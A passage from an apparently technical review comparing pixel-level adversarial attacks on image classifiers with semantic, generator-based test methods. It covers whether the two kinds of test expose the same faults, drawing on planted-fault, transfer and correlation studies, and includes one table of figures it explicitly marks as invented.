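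NatADiff took 103 seconds per picture, compared with 0.3 for PGD and 0.7 for AutoAttack, so PGD could run more than 300 times while NatADiff made one picture. NatADiff has little advantage for a tester who only wants to know whether this network can fail. The extra time makes sense when the tester needs pictures that make other networks fail too.

Collins and colleagues also showed 60 pictures to 22 people, who reported the correct class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. The question named both classes, which makes it easier to find the expected one. It also did not account for pictures that clearly contain both, such as a burger next to a banana, where "banana" is not an obvious error.

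### Weather and X-rays

In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that fog and rain harmed image search more than gradient attacks did. They altered images in about 50 ways, including FGSM and PGD, and tested whether the search systems returned pictures of the same category as the query. The tests covered three datasets and two models, Amazon's Titan and the open-source OpenCLIP.

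The study compares the odds of a wrong result on altered images with the odds on unaltered ones. Most of the odds fell because the altered tests retrieved twice as many pictures, so only the order of the methods is meaningful. On average, the odds were 21% lower for simulated weather, 36% lower for FGSM and 43% lower for PGD, which makes weather the most harmful of the three. But on photographs from a security-camera company, FGSM caused more failures in Titan than weather did.

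De Silva and colleagues tested each method at only one strength and acknowledge that other strengths could change the results, so the comparison doesn't show that weather is harder for these systems in general. They could compute exact gradients for OpenCLIP but had to estimate Titan's from its outputs. PGD also did worse than FGSM, which suggests that the PGD attack was weak if both had the same budget.

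*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) compared diffusion-made images with FGSM, PGD and C&W on three types of network. On all three, the diffusion images caused the largest drop in AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with a disease a higher score than one without it. Several of the gradient attacks brought AUROC close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. But an attacker who knows the correct labels can aim much lower, by reducing the scores of diseased patients and raising those of healthy ones, so the gradient attacks may have had room for improvement. Radiologists also need to check the diffusion images, because an edit that changes the prediction from one disease to another may have added real signs of the second disease.

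### A worked reporting table

The following table shows how a tester could report a comparison. **All the figures are invented.** Three methods test the same CIFAR-10 network on the same 500 correctly classified seeds, with two seconds per seed on the same hardware. Each method runs for the full two seconds even after it finds a failure. For each method, people take 100 seeds on which it found a failure and label the first failure from each.

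| | PGD | Square Attack | Latent-space generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and gradients | Outputs only | Outputs only |
| Limit on changes | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 8/255 | Distance in latent space |
| Classifier passes per seed | 200 forward, 200 backward | 400 forward | 100 forward |
| Decodes per seed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Training time | None | None | 6 hours |
| Tests per seed | 10 | 1 | 100 |
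| Seeds broken, average of ten runs | 44% | 30% | 70% |
| Lowest and highest run | 43–45% | 28–32% | 66–73% |
| Tests that failed | 39% | 30% | 12% |
| Labelled failures that were true errors | 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Seeds with a true error, estimated | 43% | 29% | 36% |
| Different kinds of error among 50 true errors | 31 | 29 | 38 |

A "kind of error" here is a pair of correct and wrong labels, such as a cat that the network calls a dog.

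The generator broke more seeds than PGD in every run, so Â₁₂ is 1. But only about half of its labelled failures were true errors, which reduces its rate from 70% to 0.70 × 0.52, or 36%. PGD's estimate is now seven points higher, but the margin of error from labelling only 100 failures is also about seven points. The tester can report that the generator's 26-point lead disappeared after the validity check, but they would need more labels to conclude that PGD was ahead. The generator still leads Square Attack, which has the same access to the network, by about seven points, with a similar margin of error.

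## Whether the two methods find the same faults

Counting each method's true errors, as in the invented comparison above, doesn't show whether the two methods exposed the same weakness or two different ones. If the weakness is the same, a developer who fixes the failures that PGD finds will also fix most of those the generator finds; otherwise, the developer will have to fix the two weaknesses separately.

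Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to find out:

- Planted faults. They train a network to make a known mistake and see which method's tests reveal it.
- Transfer to a repaired network. They take tests that made one network fail and run them on a network trained to resist pixel changes.
- Correlation. They score many networks on both kinds of test and see whether the same networks do well on both.

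### Planting known faults

Dunn and colleagues (2021) planted eight faults in ImageNet classifiers. For each fault, they trained a classifier on several hundred images whose labels followed an irrelevant feature. For example, they labelled pictures of castles and palaces as "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They then confirmed on separate images that the classifier had learned the bias.

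The researchers generated 200 tests for each faulty classifier with Feature Perturbations, their latent-space generator. Half the tests for the castle fault started from an image of a palace that the classifier labelled correctly, and the search changed the image until the classifier labelled it "castle". The other half went from castle to palace. The researchers counted a test as showing the fault if the planted feature had visibly changed in the expected direction, such as the sky becoming cloudier in a palace-to-castle test.

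| Planted rule | Tests showing it, first class to second | Tests showing it, second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under a clear sky, castle under a cloudy one | 67% | 73% |
| Screen switched on, monitor switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver sloping down, ballpoint pen sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on the right, cup with handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
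| Alp in strong colours, volcano in weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% |

The low figures may be partly due to the generator's limits. For example, BigGAN rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves. The classifier may also have learned some other feature that accompanies the planted one.

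Dunn and colleagues put the corresponding figure for pixel attacks at 0%. They inferred this, without measuring it, from the fact that a change too faint to see cannot make a sky cloudier. PGD could probably still change the same classifier's label from "palace" to "castle", but the developer could not tell why from the failing image. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people can learn from a failing test than about which networks fail.

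It also lacks a comparison with a classifier that has no planted fault. Castles may appear under cloudy skies more often than palaces do in BigGAN's training photographs. If so, a search for "castle" might darken the sky regardless of what the classifier relies on. Dunn and colleagues generated at least 200 tests for each of the same class pairs on EfficientNet-B4, an accurate classifier without planted faults, but they don't report how often the sky or the other features changed. They also judged the changes themselves, knowing which fault they were looking for, though they published many examples for readers to check.

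Across 1,000 seeds, every semantic test differed from its seed by more than the usual pixel budgets, which the paper gives as 3 in L2 and 16/255 in L∞. In many tests, at least one pixel value had changed by almost its full range. A pixel attack within those budgets could not have produced any of these images, but it could still have exposed the same faults. If a network recognises frogs by the colour green, a faint green tint and a new green background might both cause it to classify an image as a frog.

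### Running old tests on a repaired network

Dunn and colleagues defined two failures as coming from the same fault if one fix removes both. Adversarial training is a partial fix for sensitivity to pixel changes. If it also fixed the faults that semantic tests find, about the same share of each kind of test should stop causing failures.

Tests made for two ordinarily trained networks, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50, were then run on two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one trained against perturbations bounded in the L2 norm and the other against perturbations bounded in the L∞ norm. The table shows the share of tests that the adversarially trained networks classified correctly.

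| Tests made for | Network trained against | Pixel tests correct | Semantic tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | L2 changes | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | L∞ changes | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | L2 changes | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | L∞ changes | 32% | 22% |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that their generator finds different faults, because the semantic tests continued to cause errors more often than the gradient-based ones. The gap is wide for tests made for EfficientNet-B4, but only 10 or 11 percentage points for tests made for ResNet-50.

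Some of that gap comes from changed labels. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of their tests no longer show the seed's class, and a network that labels those tests correctly is marked wrong. If the adversarially trained networks gave the seed's label to none of those tests, their accuracy on the remaining tests made for ResNet-50 would be 25/0.8 = 31% and 22/0.8 = 28%. The gap would then be about five points for ResNet-50's tests, but still more than 20 for tests made for EfficientNet-B4.

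The two adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, classifying 57.9% and 55.5% correctly, compared with 76.2% for a standard ResNet-50. Their scores of 56% and 53% on the EfficientNet-B4 pixel tests are therefore close to their normal accuracy. For the semantic tests, the right baseline is their accuracy on the generated seeds before any change, which the paper does not report. If the first network classified only 35% of those seeds correctly, the semantic changes would have lowered its accuracy by 8 points instead of 30.

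Pixel tests often fail to transfer even to networks that nobody has repaired, as the NatADiff experiments showed. An ordinary network might therefore have resisted the EfficientNet-B4 pixel tests as well as the adversarially trained one did. Running the same tests on an ordinary network that wasn't used to make them would show how much of the gap is due to adversarial training.

This objection applies less to the tests made for ResNet-50, because the adversarially trained networks share its design. But the gap is also much smaller for those tests, so the transfer results are only weak evidence that the faults differ.

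### Attacking each network afresh

An earlier study by the same group avoids most of these problems. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) searched for new failures on each network instead of reusing old ones. They kept only seeds that the network under test classified correctly and that a majority of five people recognised as the intended class. People rejected about 53 of every 192 seeds.

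The search started with a small limit on changes to BigGAN's internal values and raised it until the tested network gave a randomly chosen wrong label. A network is more robust if it takes a larger change to produce that label. The researchers also searched the first, middle and last six of the generator's 18 layers separately, to compare coarse features such as shape with fine ones such as texture. The table gives the average size of the successful changes. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

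| Network | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 changes | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ changes | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

After pixel training, fine changes had to be 14 to 19 times as large as before to fool ResNet-50, but coarse changes had to be only about a third as large. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on texture. Pixel training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so it has to rely more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable.

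On this evidence, whether the two methods find the same faults depends on the kind of semantic change. Failures caused by altered textures share some causes with failures caused by pixel attacks, since pixel training reduces both. Failures caused by altered shapes and positions seem to have different causes, and pixel training made them easier to produce. On MNIST, however, pixel training made no difference to failures caused by coarse changes, which the researchers think is because small digits have few coarse features to vary.

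The sizes in the table are not the smallest possible. A search over all the layers can leave the first and last six unchanged, so it should never need a larger change than a search over the middle six. Yet for three of the networks it needed a change of 35 or 36, compared with 21 or 22 for the middle six. Each step raised the limit on the size of the change by 3% plus 0.1, so the sizes partly reflect how long the search took. The limit reaches 33 after about 72 steps and 89 after about 104. Pixel-trained networks might therefore look weaker on coarse changes because their gradients are easier to follow. Easier gradients alone would not explain why the search took longer on the same networks when it changed fine features.

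### Newer evidence on pixel training

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, tested pixel training against larger changes to a scene. They start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model edits the caption by adding another object or changing the dragonfly's appearance or setting, and an image generator draws the result. An object detector discards pictures in which it can't find the dragonfly. The program keeps the remaining picture with the highest loss on a stand-in classifier and can then add a second and a third edit.

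A pixel-trained ResNet-50 did no better on these pictures than an ordinary one, and neither did two ResNet-50s trained to cope with other shifts in the data. Sivakumar and colleagues also ran a control in which they generated pictures from unedited captions. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, so the edits must have caused most of the errors. The 2021 transfer experiment lacks such a control, and this one can't replace it because it used a different image generator.

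Two networks that both fall to 30% accuracy are not equally vulnerable if one started at 76% and the other at 58%, because the first has lost more. The detector's precision was 84% when seven people checked 699 pictures, so about one in six of the pictures it accepted did not contain the labelled object. Choosing the picture with the highest loss probably selects these pictures more often. They count as errors for almost every network, which makes the networks look more alike than they are.

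The study also found that different networks have trouble with the same edits. Adding a hot-air balloon gave the hardest picture for all six stand-in networks in 569 cases, and it lowered the accuracy of three other networks by 11.9 points. Shared weaknesses would help explain why semantic tests transfer so well, with or without a repair. But ImageNet has a balloon class, so "balloon" may sometimes be a reasonable label for the edited picture.

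Results on face recognition are similar. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called BoundStyle, which makes small moves in StyleGAN3's latent space, changing features such as age, pose and lighting, until a network no longer matches two photographs of the same person. Training on pixel perturbations changed accuracy under BoundStyle by only about one percentage point.

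The same training raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points under DiffPrivate, an attack that edits faces with a diffusion model. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible edits. Defences that remove noise weakened DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points, but weakened BoundStyle by no more than 6. Pixel training can therefore appear to help against semantic changes when it is actually countering pixel noise the generator added. A tester can check for this by compressing or slightly blurring the failing images and seeing whether they still fail.

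Pixel training doesn't carry over well to every other test that alters pixels, either, as the RobOT study found with coverage-guided tests.

### When pixel training helps

Pixel training can also reduce reliance on misleading features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied this in a simple mathematical model in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. A linear classifier receives two features. The first always matches the label, as a building's shape might, and the second usually does, as the sky might. They train one classifier on clean data, use its gradients to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on data where the second feature gives no information about the label.

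Earlier theoretical work found that adversarial training can increase reliance on the sky. Wang, Pan and Wang show that training with L∞ perturbations often reduces this reliance when the sky is only moderately correlated with the label. It can also do so when the correlation is very strong, if the classes are easier to tell apart by the building's shape than by the sky.

To see why, suppose each feature has an average value of 1 when it points to the correct class and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The building always points to the correct class and the sky does so 75% of the time, so their overall averages are 1 and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A perturbation of 0.25 against the correct label lowers these to 0.75 and 0.25. The sky loses half its signal and the building only a quarter, so the second classifier relies more on the building.

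Now suppose that the sky is right 95% of the time and its values are 2 and −2. The same perturbation lowers its average from 1.8 to 1.55, a loss of only 14%. The building still loses a quarter of its signal, so the second classifier relies more on the sky.

Wang, Pan and Wang tested their theory only on artificial data, but adversarial training has also helped on real recordings. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) trained networks on recordings aimed at particular birds and tested them on recordings of whole soundscapes. Adversarial training improved accuracy despite this shift. The paper also cites earlier studies that found similar benefits under other natural shifts. Its own evidence comes from sound, where the misleading features may be quite different from those in photographs.

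These results are compatible with the harm Dunn and colleagues found. They searched for the change most likely to fool each network, whereas the bird recordings differ from the training data in ways that weren't chosen to cause errors. A network can improve on average under natural shifts and still become easier to fool with a carefully chosen change of shape.

### Comparing scores across many networks

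If the same faults caused both kinds of failure, networks that resist pixel attacks should usually cope well with natural changes too. The largest comparison of this kind beyond classification is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. Each network's two main scores are its worst result under several 20-step attacks and its worst result under simulated corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and fog.

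For segmentation, L∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 brought nearly every network's score close to zero, leaving almost no differences to compare. With L2 attacks, the main analysis found a positive but not strong correlation between the two scores. The paper calls this correlation strong in its summary but says in its appendix that a high correlation is lacking. Object detectors showed no correlation, but their worst scores under corruption were so low that the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from them.

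Even the positive result for segmentation is hard to interpret. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary images also did better under L2 attacks and, to some extent, under corruption. The correlation could therefore reflect how good each network is overall, even if the two methods found unrelated faults. Comparing only networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images would reduce this problem.

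The attack scores may also rank networks wrongly, which can hide a real correlation. Mask2Former, one of the segmentation networks, seemed slightly more robust than the others under 20-step PGD. With 40 steps and a smaller budget of 2/255, its mIoU (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) was only 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer, a rival network. The researchers conclude that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust.

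Most of the natural changes in the benchmark are simulated, and several resemble pixel noise more than a change to the scene. For segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes street scenes, average scores under the simulated corruptions closely tracked scores on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The corruptions therefore seem a fair substitute for bad weather, but they are a poor test of how networks respond to new shapes, objects or backgrounds.

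### Does semantic training help against PGD?

Fewer experiments examine the reverse, whether training on semantic tests improves robust accuracy under PGD. The closest evidence comes from StyleAT, the training method that Shapira and colleagues built around a fast version of BoundStyle. The table shows the accuracy of one face-recognition network on 216 pairs of photographs, under attacks of medium strength. DOA is an older defence that trains on images with adversarial patches.

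| Training | BoundStyle | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| DOA | 69.4% | 85.6% |
| StyleAT | 84.3% | 86.6% |

StyleAT improved accuracy under DiffPrivate, an attack it had not used in training. The improvement may not mean that semantic training carries over to other semantic attacks, because StyleAT also trains on pixel perturbations, which help against DiffPrivate's noise. DOA did almost as well against DiffPrivate without using BoundStyle. The gain under BoundStyle is better evidence for semantic training, though on a second set of faces it fell to less than one point at the highest strength.

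None of these figures measures accuracy under PGD alone. However, Shapira and colleagues included pixel perturbations as a separate part of StyleAT's training to counter the noise in some semantic attacks, which suggests that semantic edits alone may not have given enough protection.

Retraining on SegRMT's simulated camera faults improved results on PGD images, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the study appears to have reused old PGD images.

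Geometry is another reason to expect training on latent changes to give limited protection against PGD. SINVAD's MNIST model has 400 latent coordinates and the images have 784 pixels, so small latent changes can move a digit in at most 400 independent directions, while PGD can use all 784. The training might still make a network more stable in the other directions, but it does not require that stability.

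To test directly whether the two methods find the same faults, researchers could train four copies of the same network: one on ordinary images, one with PGD examples added, one with semantic tests added and one with both. They would then run a new PGD attack and a new semantic search on each copy, check the labels of the semantic tests, and report accuracy on unaltered images and unchanged generated seeds. If the copy trained with only semantic tests added kept more of its accuracy under PGD than the ordinary copy did, the two methods would be finding at least some of the same faults.
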